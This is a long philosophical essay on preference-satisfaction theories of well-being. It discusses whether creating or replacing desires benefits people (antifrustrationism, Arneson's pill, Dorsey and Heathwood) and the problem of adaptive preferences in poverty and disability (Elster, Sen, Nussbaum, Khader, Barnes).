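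Now suppose a bystander can't stop the hypnotist, but knows what he is about to do. The book takes a week to arrive, so the bystander has to order it before the woman wants it. Ordering it also seems to benefit her, since she will want the book by the time it comes. According to *Bystander Benefit*, if a bystander knows that someone will come to want something and brings it about now, he benefits that person.

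The trouble for the reactive view appears when we compare all four possible outcomes. Let 0 stand for how well off she is without the desire, and let a frustrated desire count as −1:

| | She doesn't get the book | She gets the book |
|---|---|---|
| No hypnosis | 0 | 0 |
| Hypnosis | −1 | ? |

Both principles imply that the missing number is higher than −1, since getting the book makes her better off once she has the desire or is certain to acquire it. If a satisfied desire counts as 1, the missing number is 1, and hypnotising her and buying her the book would take her from 0 to 1. She would then benefit from acquiring a satisfied desire, which the reactive theorist denies.

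She can't solve the problem by saying that the implanted desire doesn't count, as some theorists say of desires with the wrong kind of cause. If it didn't count, the whole bottom row would be 0, and the book would do the woman no good even after the hypnosis. So the desire has to count when someone is deciding whether to buy the book, but the hypnotist mustn't be able to benefit the woman by creating it.

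### Antifrustrationism

One solution is to put 0 in the empty cell. The book then improves the woman's position from −1 to 0, but hypnosis and the book together leave her where she started. *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige's view that frustrated preferences are bad and satisfied ones merely not bad, implies this result. Fehige holds that having a satisfied preference and having no such preference are, other things being equal, "equally good".

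Peter Singer has compared this view to a ledger, in which creating a preference enters a debt and satisfying it only cancels that debt. Kate's pill creates a preference that the red paint already satisfies, so the debt is cancelled at once and she is no better off. The debt model also explains why satisfying a desire is worthwhile once someone has it, as both of Dietz's principles require.

Antifrustrationism is still a preference view. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, the collection that contains his chapter, express the belief that welfare is in essence "all about preferences". But the theory ranks universes very differently from a theory that also counts satisfaction as a good. Suppose everyone in each universe has ten equally strong preferences. In A, people have clean rivers but lack a footbridge they want. In B, they want three things they don't have. In B*, someone has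 matched all their preferences to their surroundings. An empty universe has no preferences at all, so it gets 0 on either method. The other scores are for each inhabitant:

| Universe | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Antifrustrationist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| B* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Antifrustrationism doesn't make all universes equal, since B ranks below A, but it faces a new form of the equal-goodness objection. No universe can score above 0, so all universes without frustration tie with each other and with the empty universe, however many people live in them and however much those people love their lives. On this view, A is worse than a universe in which nobody ever lived, because A lacks one footbridge. An empty universe can't be good or bad for its inhabitants, since it has none, but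 antifrustrationists do compare having satisfied preferences with having no preferences.

Antifrustrationism may match our intuition about Kate, but it too counts the alteration of B as an improvement. Although the new wish for foul rivers brings no benefit on this theory, the alteration also removes frustrated preferences, which raises the score from −3 to 0. Cleaning the rivers would raise the score as far only if the people also got everything else they wanted.

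The same reasoning applies to single lives. On Fehige's view, a woman who gets everything she wants has a life no better for her than never having been born, and if even one of her wishes goes unsatisfied, her life is worse. Fehige accepts these implications. The philosopher David Benatar, who has argued that coming into existence is always a harm, is also willing to accept them, and Toby Handfield has defended a version of the theory. Dietz expects that many people would hesitate to follow Fehige. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, lists published criticisms by Gustaf Arrhenius, Sven Danielsson, Nils Holtug and several others on its page *Antifrustrationism*, and invites someone to write a defence.

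A defender can point out that the theory doesn't imply that contented people should die. Most of us want to go on living, so our deaths would frustrate strong preferences. We may also be unable to set aside our own wish to exist when we imagine the empty universe, where nobody has that wish. But this defence doesn't cover the newborn, who has no wishes about her future. According to antifrustrationism, a long and happy life can't benefit her, and any disappointment in it makes it worse for her.

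Dietz also argues that antifrustrationism isn't what reactive theorists were looking for. They were concerned about people's autonomy and about changing desires to fit the world, and neither concern requires a gloomy view of life. Antifrustrationism identifies one kind of state, frustration, as bad for people and directs us to avoid it, rather than directing us to the particular things people already want. A hedonist who thought that pain was bad but pleasure wasn't good might treat pain the same way. So the theory resembles the proactive view more than the reactive one, except that it counts only losses. This seems right, and it explains why the theory recommends removing frustrated preferences as readily as satisfying them.

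### Ignoring future desires

Another solution is to ignore future desires. On this view, before the hypnosis, creating and satisfying a desire for the book wouldn't benefit the woman, because she doesn't yet want it. Once the hypnosis has made her want the book, getting it does benefit her. The same facts about her life therefore support different judgements at different times.

Dietz rejects this view for several reasons. People can benefit from saving money even if they don't yet care about old age, because they will need the money later. The view also makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. If what is best for a person is whatever she now most wants, a mother who most wants to give up her career for a sick child does what is best for herself. The view also conflicts with Bystander Benefit, because the bystander has to order the book before the woman has the desire.

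It is also strange for judgements about her whole life to change as time passes when everything in it happens as everyone expected. *When* someone benefits is a separate question, which *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) addresses for cases in which what a person wants comes about only after she has stopped wanting it, or before she starts. A theorist could say that the woman benefits next week rather than today and still think that next week's benefit makes her life better now.

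The problem is worse for whole universes. B* includes everything that happens there, from the first inhabitants to the last, so there is no obvious time at which to judge it. If we count only the desires its people have at the time of judgement, foul rivers are bad for them until the alteration, when they stop wanting clean rivers and start wanting foul ones, and good for them afterwards. Actualism has a similar defect, since on one version the better universe is whichever one comes about.

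### Benefits that depend on who is judging

Dietz thinks a reactive theorist who rejects antifrustrationism should distinguish between the hypnotist and the bystander. The woman's desire lies in the future for both of them, but only the hypnotist can determine whether she will have it. This suggests a theory Dietz calls *Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism*. On this theory, from the perspective of a given judge at a given time, a satisfied desire benefits a person only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that judge does at that time.

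Before the hypnosis, whether the woman acquires the desire depends on the hypnotist, so he can't claim that creating and satisfying it would benefit her. The bystander can't affect whether she acquires it, so from his perspective the desire counts, and ordering the book benefits her. After the hypnosis, the hypnotist can't affect this either, so he too can benefit her by buying the book. The theory therefore satisfies both of Dietz's principles and still implies that the hypnotist has no reason, for her sake, to create the desire.

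But on this view, how well a woman's life goes is always relative to a judge and a time. Her sister may have far more power over her desires than a stranger does. Even if the two knew exactly the same facts about her life, one could correctly judge that it goes well while the other correctly judged that it goes badly. We ordinarily assume that at least one of them would be mistaken.

The theory also counts some created desires that the reactive theorist wants to exclude. The bystander counts the woman's desire for the book, so he should regard the hypnosis and the book together as a benefit to her. The hypnotist should agree afterward. If the woman can't prevent the hypnosis, she should even welcome it beforehand, since her new desire won't depend on anything she does. Before the hypnosis, only the hypnotist must deny that he would be benefiting her. Dietz calls this a "weird kind of paternalism",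 and it is hard to see how it respects her autonomy.

For the same reason, the proposal does little to answer the equal-goodness objection. It requires an engineer who could alter the people of B to ignore the preferences she would create. But most people who compare A with B* can't create either universe, so they have no effect on what the inhabitants want. For them, a love of foul rivers counts as much as a love of clean ones, and the two universes can still be equally good.

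### Whether there is reason to create desires

A preference theorist could accept the proactive view of well-being but change her view of what people have reason to do. Dale Dorsey suggested in 2019 that someone has a self-interested reason to act only if the act would promote something she would want whether or not she did it. Kate wouldn't care about the tree unless she took the pill, so on this view the prospect of satisfying that desire gives her no self-interested reason to take it. Dorsey still accepts that new satisfied desires can make a person better off.

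Dietz objects that if the pill would make Kate better off, it is hard to see why she has no self-interested reason to take it. We may be confident that she has none, but probably because we doubt the pill would do her any good. He grants that other reasons can weigh against creating desires, such as being true to oneself or respecting another person's autonomy. A proactive theorist can use them to explain why nobody should alter the people of B against their will. But these reasons will sometimes be weaker than the gain in well-being, and they may not apply to Kate if she doesn't mind taking the pill. In that case, the proactive theorist has to conclude that she should take it.

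Forrester reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people might choose between new desires. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. If we judge each desire by how well it would turn out for the person who had it, woodworking seems the better choice because it is easier to satisfy. But desires that the world already satisfies are easier still, and the desire machine gives its users only desires of this kind. They want everything to be as it is, so they lose any motive to act and become lethargic.

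Forrester would avoid this result by giving more weight to satisfied desires whose objects are more worth wanting. Watching birds is presumably more worth wanting than a red tree in a city one may never visit, so a friend who comes to love birdwatching gains more than Kate does. The daily dose would also count for little. This weighting explains the cases better than either the proactive or the reactive view, because it doesn't depend on whether the desire is new. Like the endorsement theories, it can rank A above B*.

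A drawback of this theory is that preferences alone no longer determine how good a universe is for its inhabitants. Forrester admits that this departs from pure subjectivism, but calls the departure only partial, since what is worth wanting can differ between individuals. Dog food, for instance, is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. Anyone who uses this theory to rank A above B* would therefore have to explain why foul rivers aren't worth wanting for the people of B*, especially if whoever altered these people also changed their bodies so that the water didn't harm them.

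## Whether replacing a person's values can be good for that person

Kate gave nothing up when she took her pill, because she had never thought about the tree. But most people already care about particular people, places and pursuits, and changing their values thoroughly would mean removing some of these attachments. The people of B, for instance, would lose their love of clean rivers. Even if gaining a new satisfied desire can benefit someone, it doesn't follow that she benefits when that desire replaces her love of something else.

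### A pill that erases attachments

The philosopher Richard Arneson described such a replacement in 2006. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. He is then offered a pill that would erase all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill has no side effects, and his desires would be better satisfied over his life if he took it.

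A ledger shows how a simple total treats the offer. The numbers are invented, and a desire counts only while he has it:

| What he wants | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| His marriage to Sam | 30 | 0 |
| His family and friends | 25 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 20 | 0 |
| Mountain biking | 10 | 0 |
| To keep these attachments | 5 | −5 |
| Sermons, television and the rest | 0 | 105 |
| **Total** | **90** | **100** |

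He still wants to keep his attachments when he swallows the pill, so that wish counts against taking it. Even so, the total favours the pill by 100 to 90.

The zeros may seem too generous to the pill, because Arneson wanted to spend the rest of his life with Sam and won't if he takes it. If we instead count each erased desire as frustrated, the first four rows come to −85 with the pill, and the pill's total falls to 15. But a stronger pill could make the new desires worth 200 instead of 105, which would raise the total to 110. As long as we simply add and subtract, enough new satisfaction can make up for any loss.

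Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the pill doesn't deceive Arneson, who would really hear the sermons and watch the television. Parfit's suggestion that we go by preferences about whole lives doesn't settle the matter either, because before taking the pill Arneson would prefer the life with Sam, and afterwards he would prefer the life he had.

### Rawls's bare persons

Barry was answering a complaint that John Rawls made in his 1982 essay *Social unity and primary goods*. Rawls argued that theories of this kind treat us as *bare persons*, who would abandon any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

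A bare person could be married to Sam, but would leave for whatever brought more well-being. St. Jules asks whether someone can really cherish people while being willing to leave them for that reason.

A preference theorist can answer that accepting an account of well-being doesn't require people to think in this way. Someone who is always ready to leave probably has a worse marriage, so he may be more satisfied if he never thinks about totals. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory would make us fickle, but it doesn't answer the pill case, because the altered life has the higher total whether or not Arneson thinks about totals.

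Some people may already be bare persons. St. Jules grants that Arneson might care more about his own satisfaction than about Sam, his friends and his work combined, so taking the pill would be true to what he cares about most. But if we simply add up satisfaction, everyone else should take the pill too.

Barry thought that Rawls had misread the theory, because what matters is satisfying the wants a person actually has. When Arneson is deciding whether to take the pill, he doesn't want sermons or television, so the new desires it would give him don't count. Taking the pill therefore scores −5, while refusing it scores 90.

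Barry's reading is the reactive view, so it has the same difficulties with early death and with people who want almost nothing. Many preference theorists also hold a different theory. Heathwood, for example, adopted the simple total in 2011. Rawls didn't misread the simple total, so its defenders need a different response to the pill.

### Reasons that don't depend on the change

Dorsey's principle is that a person has self-interested, or *prudential*, reason to promote only what she wants independently of the act in question. It comes from *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018; in print 2019).

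In Dorsey's main example, Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut and would pass the remaining tests. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. If she would be equally satisfied either way, a preference theorist seems committed to saying that she has no more prudential reason to choose one than the other. Dorsey thinks that Faith owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

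The usual difficulty of changing one's preferences can't explain this, because Dorsey stipulates that the pill is easy to take and certain to work. He says that counting only idealised preferences doesn't help either, since a pill could alter those too.

Dorsey explains this by combining his principle with the object reading of the preference view, on which the good thing for Faith is being an astronaut. She wants to be an astronaut whether or not she takes the pill, so she has a reason to take the tests. She would prefer to remain a pilot only if she took the pill, so that preference gives her no reason to take it. He concludes that taking the pill is "aprudent", meaning that prudence neither supports nor forbids it, and that Faith would be imprudent in failing to become an astronaut.

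On this view, the pill would raise Arneson's total from 90 to 100, but he would still have no self-interested reason to take it.

Dietz objects that the intuition behind the proposal is about well-being itself. Dorsey discusses an athlete who could either pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success or take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey says it would be a "terrible tragedy" for him to settle for shuffleboard. Dietz replies that anyone who finds this a tragedy surely thinks the pill would make the athlete worse off, whereas Dorsey has to say that it would make him better off even though he has no prudential reason to take it.

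Dietz also thinks that Dorsey could not drop claims about how well off people are and keep only claims about prudential reasons, because prudential reasons are by definition reasons that concern a person's well-being. The objection seems right. Dorsey explains why Arneson might refuse the pill, but he leaves Arneson's total well-being as it was, and by that measure taking the pill would have made Arneson's life go better.

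### Thinking a little longer

Dorsey defended his view at greater length in a 2021 book. Heathwood's reply, *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...* (2024), argues that people serve their own interests equally well by adapting their desires to the world or the world to their desires. If Faith would be equally well off either way, he can't see how prudence could recommend one option over the other.

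Heathwood suspects that three details of Faith's story distort our judgement. People dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to go into space for a long time, and being an astronaut looks like a greater achievement than being a pilot. So he imagines a man called Riesen, who must paint his new house either white or grey. Riesen now prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer. He will be permanently happy with whichever colour he picks, he already has all the relevant information, and he would lose nothing by thinking longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that Riesen should choose white at once, because he would prefer grey only after further thought. Heathwood finds this implausible, and he seems right.

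In another of his cases, Steven has severe depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. Two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He doesn't care what the weather is like or which weather he will come to prefer. He should obviously take the drug that would make him prefer the cold. But he would have that preference only because he took the drug, so it is unclear how Dorsey could count it in the drug's favour.

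These cases show that Dorsey's principle excludes too much, but not that Arneson might as well take his pill. Riesen has no attachment to white, and Steven has no weather preference to lose. Dorsey separates whims from values. If someone doesn't mind whether she gets what she wants or takes a pill to want something else, he doubts that her preference represents her values. So a preference theorist can agree with Heathwood about paint and weather and still think it matters when a pill removes a man's love for his spouse.

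Heathwood also describes a version of Faith's case in which she would change her mind just by thinking longer. This version is harder to set aside, because Faith does care about going into space. Most people wouldn't tell her to stop thinking to protect her ambition. They might say that a change she reaches by reflection is her own in a way that a drug's effect isn't, but a theorist who counts only satisfaction can't give that explanation.

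Heathwood also draws a way to favour the astronaut without separating reasons from well-being from the desire account that Sidgwick discussed. On that account, a person's future good is what she would now want if she foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of her choices. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on this account that future is better for her as well as more prudent. But because the account depends on what she would want now, it has the same trouble with saving for old age as any theory that ignores future desires.

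### When a preference ought to change

Other replacements look like plain improvements. Zinke uses the tone-deaf teenager and the honeymoon couple to argue against counting only the preferences that people already have. If the only way to help the teenager were to satisfy her existing dream, nobody could help her.

She puts the burden of proof on people who give existing preferences priority. She finds it immediately appealing that satisfying preferences is valuable, but much less obvious that only satisfying existing preferences is. Yet she doesn't think every change in preferences is acceptable. For example, she thinks we should feed a starving man rather than persuade him to want death.

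Zinke's rule, which she offers only as an illustration, is to change preferences only where we can't satisfy them. It handles these cases well, since it lets us change the preference of the teenager, whose dream is impossible, but not those of Faith, who can become an astronaut, or Arneson, who already has what he wants. Zinke also mentions rules based on whether a person adapts her preferences deliberately or unconsciously, or whether she endorses the change on reflection, but she fears that preference utilitarians couldn't justify most of these alternatives either.

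Zinke asks which acts are morally right, but her cases also bear on what benefits people. One can explain the teenager's gain without treating new satisfied desires as good in themselves. If she keeps her dream, she faces years of disappointment. She presumably also wants to be good at something and to enjoy her time with her friends. She does better with painting, judged by the desires she has or would have had anyway. Arneson's existing desires don't support his pill in this way, so someone can accept Zinke's examples and still deny that the pill would be good for him.

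### Changes against a person's wishes

St. Jules denies that replacing a person's values can be good for that person. He changes Arneson's example so that the new desires are harder to look down on. In his version, the pill would make Arneson obsessed with reading about science. Arneson would live modestly and read happily, without Sam, his friends, philosophy or his bicycle, and would be more satisfied on every measure.

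St. Jules still thinks that taking the pill would be worse for Arneson if he preferred not to. Everything Arneson cares about now, and would have gone on caring about, favours his present life. St. Jules thinks that attitudes created by the pill shouldn't outweigh that loss, however strong they are.

He appeals to the *Platinum Rule*, which tells us to treat others as they would have us treat them. If we force the pill on Arneson, we treat him in a way he rejects at that moment. Leaving him alone treats him as he wishes throughout his life, because he never comes to have the attitudes that would have welcomed the pill.

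People are sometimes wrong about what is best for them, so perhaps Arneson is making a mistake. St. Jules replies that such mistakes usually involve neglecting attitudes that a person has or will have. For example, a young woman who saves nothing neglects what she will want when she is old. Arneson neglects no such attitudes, because he will have the new ones only if he takes the pill.

#### Consent, indirect harm and incomparability

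A defender of totals could agree that nobody should give Arneson the pill without his consent, but still hold that the pill would be good for him. St. Jules finds this unsatisfying. If the pill would be better for Arneson, someone who withholds it isn't acting for his sake. And a rule that only forbids me to manipulate people gives me no reason to stop anyone else from doing it.

The first of these points is weaker than he suggests. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion that would do her good, and many people think that doctors must respect her refusal. Doctors can do so without claiming that she is better off untreated. So the wrongness of forcing the pill on Arneson doesn't by itself show that the pill would be bad for him.

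The defender can also argue that overriding people's consent tends to turn out badly for them and makes others less willing to trust and cooperate. St. Jules thinks these indirect harms are probably good reasons against doing so in practice, but he thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson even without them.

One could also reply that the two sets of attitudes are too different to compare, so the two lives would be incomparable in how good they are for Arneson. St. Jules quotes Arneson's remark that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident. Yet most people would snatch the pill away from a friend and think they were doing it for him.

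#### Whose wishes, and when

The accident also raises a problem for the Platinum Rule, as a commenter on his essay pointed out. People's wishes change over time, so we need to know which of them count. If only their present wishes count, we should ignore even changes that will come naturally with age. If we count the wishes they would have over their lifetime if we did nothing, the rule fails in the accident. Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet. If we do nothing, he will spend most of his life glad that he took it, so under the rule we should not warn him.

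St. Jules admits he isn't completely convinced of the rule, but he still thinks adding new attitudes differs from overlooking attitudes people will have anyway. One could count only the wishes Arneson will have whatever we do. He loves Sam now whether we warn him or not, which favours the warning. But his later love for Sam depends on our warning him, so this version doesn't count most of what he would lose.

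Another commenter suggested that the pill is bad for Arneson because it partly replaces him with someone else. The more anyone manipulates his values, the less the future person is him, so a gain in satisfaction would have to outweigh that loss of identity. St. Jules replies that people fall in and out of love without becoming different people. A pill could remove Arneson's most important attachment without changing his memories, personality or intelligence, and it would still seem to take something from him.

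None of this is an objection to voluntary changes. Many people have longings they can't satisfy and would gladly lose. St. Jules accepts that a pill could be good for someone who wants greater satisfaction with her life for its own sake, or who would otherwise suffer more, because the change then serves attitudes she already has or would have had. He also considers a compromise: replacing someone's values against her wishes can be good for her, but only if she gains much more than she loses. This would keep more of the ordinary idea that a large enough benefit can make up for a loss, but he rejects it because it still imposes other people's standards on her.

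### Fitting a person to her good

Rosati's point about the surgeon helps explain why the pill's results don't reassure us. She argues that the things someone has made a person care about may be as alien to that person as things he or she could never care about.

A preference theorist can reply that television would suit Arneson perfectly once he had taken the pill. Rosati answers that the pill would have changed him to fit television. A fit produced that way doesn't show that the change was good for him.

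The philosopher David Sobel notes that perfectionists, who think a good life fulfils a person's nature, can claim to respect her point just as preference theorists can. Perfectionists would say her good has to suit the nature she already has. On either account, the complaint is about someone who had her own character before anybody changed it.

### The alteration and the life that follows

To turn the people of A into the people of B*, someone would have to pollute their rivers and make them love the result. This takes them from 8 to −6 by the values they have now and would otherwise have kept. The diagonal comparison shows no loss because it gives 8 both before and after. The arguments against Arneson's pill apply fully here. On St. Jules's view the change is worse for the people of A, on Dorsey's they have no prudential reason to accept it, and on Rosati's someone has changed them to suit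 their rivers.

The people of B differ because their rivers are already foul. By their own values, the alteration does not benefit them, and it may take away an attachment they want to keep. But if nobody could ever clean the rivers, they would be more like Zinke's teenager, and some of them might ask for the alteration to be rid of a longing that could never be satisfied.

A girl born in B* a century after the alteration grew up beside a foul river and has always loved it. She lost no earlier attachment, and she never had other values by which her life could count as a loss. Her upbringing taught her to love the river, just as the upbringing of people in A taught them to love theirs. Rosati's complaint doesn't apply to her unless it is always wrong for an upbringing to fit a child to her surroundings.

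So replacing people's values can be bad for them even if those born afterwards have lives that are good for them. The same distinction applies within a single life. A man who was kidnapped when he was young and left in another country may have a happy marriage there. It doesn't follow that the kidnappers did him a favour, or that his marriage is bad for him.

A critic who ranks A above B* is comparing two alternatives, which doesn't mean that anyone moves from one to the other. An argument about what people lose in such a move therefore can't show that those born in B* are worse off than the people of A. If anything, it counts against changing the values of those born in B*. Suppose reformers arrived in B*, cleaned the rivers and forced everyone to love clean water. The girl's universe would fall from 8 to −6 by her own values, and St. Jules's argument would count against the reformers just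 as it counted against whoever altered her ancestors.

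## Contentment in bad conditions, and how far people adapt

People often come to want what they have without anyone altering them. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox wants some ripe grapes high on a trellis. When he can't reach them, he says they are too green and fit only for louts.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used this fable to raise a problem for utilitarians in *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. Since the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences finds no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he won't get them, so his preferences are a poor justification for denying him the grapes. Elster calls preferences that people form in response to the limits on what they can get *adaptive preferences*.

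The problem gets worse as people adapt more. If preferences adapted without limit, people would be content with whatever a government did, and a theory on which the government should satisfy their preferences would give it no guidance. This resembles the claim that all universes are equally good for their inhabitants, except that here preferences come to match conditions through an ordinary psychological process.

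Elster thinks it may be perfectly rational to fit one's desires to the world deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they try to want only what they can have. He calls this *character planning*. The fox doesn't plan his change, since a blind drive alters his preferences without his awareness. One of the chapter's epigraphs is the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept what one can't change and courage to change what one can. That is close to the rule Zinke considered, of changing preferences only where we can't satisfy them. The fox doesn't follow this rule, because he stops wanting the grapes without considering whether he could find a way to reach them.

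This explains why the fox looks foolish, but not why he is worse off than a Buddhist who has trained himself out of wanting grapes, since neither has a frustrated desire for them. If the fox has talked himself into a false belief about how the grapes taste, a theorist who counts idealised preferences can say that he is missing something, because he would want them if he knew the facts. But if his tastes have changed, so that even the sweetest grapes are now too sour for him, full information wouldn't bring the desire back.

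### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen applied the problem to poverty. His examples include the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the housewife under her husband's control. People with no prospect of anything better may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, since constant longing would be hard to bear. If we go by their desires, they can seem to be doing well. Sen also cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers surveyed, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, even though widows were among the most deprived people in that society.

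The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who put up with very bad treatment. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men, with no chance of promotion, and didn't protest. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them otherwise, they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If felt satisfaction were the measure of how well off they were, the programme would have made them worse off, at least until the water came.

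Nussbaum (2001) concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and admits that it includes many things women over the ages haven't wanted for themselves. To limit the paternalism of such a list, she makes the ability to do or be these things the political goal. For example, a woman should be able to vote or earn her own living, but nobody should force her to.

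A conclusion about policy isn't yet a conclusion about well-being. A government can owe Jayamma equal pay even if she doesn't mind earning less, just as a thief must return a monk's blanket even if the monk has stopped caring about it. To turn these cases into an objection to the preference view, a critic needs a further argument:

1. If the preference view is true, people who have fully adapted to deprivation have lives that are as good for them as the lives of other equally satisfied people.
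2. Their lives are not that good for them.
3. Therefore, the preference view is false.

The argument is valid, but defenders of the preference view can question whether the people in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples have fully adapted, or whether people who fully adapt are badly off.

### Whether deprived people have what they want

Harriet Baber argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) that the critics misunderstand what a preference is. In her view, someone who equates well-being with getting what one wants can readily explain why life goes badly for poor women in the Global South.

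According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She was resigned to it, which is different from wanting it. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to live prefers one misery to another without wanting either, so the preference view doesn't count her life as good for her.

Serene Khader, an American philosopher who writes about development, also warns against reading preferences off choices. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes several mistakes that aid workers make. These include assuming that people who make the best of a bad situation prefer it all things considered, and overlooking trade-offs that someone else has imposed. For instance, a woman may risk HIV infection because refusing her husband unprotected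 sex would cost her his income and put her in physical danger. It would be a mistake to conclude that she prefers unprotected sex or is failing to stand up for herself. The reviewer finds this an odd example of a trade-off between different goods, since the woman may simply be choosing the less immediate threat to her life. On either reading, she wants to be both healthy and safe but can't be.

The village in Andhra Pradesh is a harder case, because the women there seem not to have wanted clean water. But they presumably wanted to be well and wanted their children to live. If the water made them ill, it frustrated these desires whether or not they knew the cause, just as the hidden affair frustrated Paul's desire for a faithful wife. So a preference theorist can say that the water was bad for the women all along and that the programme made them aware of it. The programme may not have left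 their preferences any less satisfied, even though the women felt less satisfied afterwards.

I think this reply answers most of the real cases. Critics often describe people who have stopped complaining, or who don't know what is harming them, and neither shows that they have what they want. Khader adds that deprived people usually still want some of the things that are good for them, even if they don't want others. A woman may think she deserves less food than her brothers and still very much want to learn to read.

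Still, somebody could adapt completely. She might know she could be healthier, freer and better paid, and not want any of it. The critic's argument applies fully to her.

### Whether adaptation is the real fault

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He uses the term for both new preferences that people form in response to their feasible options and old ones that they change in response to them, so adaptive preferences are very common. Someone who grew up far from the coast may love hiking and have no interest in sailing. Most people fall in love with someone they have met. It would be strange to say these loves count for less because other options were out of reach.

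Bruckner judges an adaptive preference by whether the person endorses it after thinking about it. If she does, it is as good a guide to action as her other preferences. A hiker who learns that she would have sailed if she had grown up by the sea can accept this and keep hiking. Bruckner also resists the view that people with the talent for more waste their lives if they lower their aspirations to avoid frustration.

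He admits that he hasn't said exactly what reflection involves. People can still endorse irrational preferences after some thought, but nobody could meet a requirement to know everything relevant about every alternative. The test also won't fully satisfy Sen and Nussbaum, because a woman who has learned since childhood to serve her husband may still endorse this on reflection. The people of B* would presumably endorse their love of foul rivers too.

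Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. His argument seems plausible when we separate what a person wants from how she came to want it. Suppose a rich heiress with every opportunity decides that she wants to live as her husband's servant, without pay, schooling or friends. Anyone who thinks this life is bad for the poor woman who adapted to it will probably think it is bad for the heiress too, although limited options played no part in her preference. The hiker's preference is adaptive, but nobody finds it troubling.

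So the servant's life itself seems to bother us, whatever caused her to want it. That makes the objection more direct but less distinctive, because a critic who says her life is bad for her even though she wants it is relying on an objective list. The fact that the woman adapted gives the critic no extra argument for such a list.

Khader accepts that adaptation alone isn't the fault. She rejects Elster's requirements that an adaptive preference be irrational or unconscious, or involve downgrading an option. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

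- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
- We believe she might give it up if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

She avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to present deprived people as mere victims. She also denies that they lack autonomy. They may be choosing reasonably among poor options, so she thinks outsiders should help them only by deliberating with them about what flourishing would involve.

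This definition explains why the hiker doesn't need help, but it can't be used to argue against the preference view, because it assumes a standard of flourishing that doesn't depend on what the person wants. This is so even though Khader deliberately keeps the standard vague and minimal. The clause about better conditions is more useful to a preference theorist, who can treat it as a test of what someone would want if she knew more. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds quickly, which suggests that their earlier contentment depended partly on ignorance. Khader admits that some people would not prefer flourishing even after deliberating, and regards them as the difficult cases for her theory.

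The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also has doubts about the term. Khader allows that a choice based on an adaptive preference can be rational, and that outsiders should then change only the conditions. The reviewer asks why we should then call the preference adaptive, instead of saying that the woman chose under bad conditions. This objection seems right to me, and it supports Baber's reply.

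### Disabled people who say their lives go well

When a disabled person says that her life is good, many people suspect that she has only adapted her preferences to what she can get. The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes one account on which a preference is adaptive when it is for a suboptimal option. Whether a disabled life is suboptimal is the question in dispute, so nobody can use that account to dismiss disabled people's testimony without independent evidence that disability makes lives worse.

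Barnes holds that physical disability is a *mere difference*, which would not make people worse off in a society that treated them fairly. Interviewed for Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, she said she somewhat regrets the word "mere", because a substantial disability is one of the most significant things in a person's life. She contrasts disability with loneliness, victimisation and despair, which are robustly connected with reduced well-being.

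Her argument applies to premise 2 above. Critics who say that a contented person is badly off need a reason beyond their own dislike of her situation. They have one for some deprivations, such as hunger, which makes people weak and ill when they usually want to be strong and well. The reasons are less clear for deafness or paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed her assistants to reposition her every twenty minutes. She also ran a private therapy practice, owned a home, travelled, made art by mouth and took her blender out to dinner with friends. Her account is mostly about what she did, so critics can't explain it away by saying that she had learned to feel cheerful about very little.

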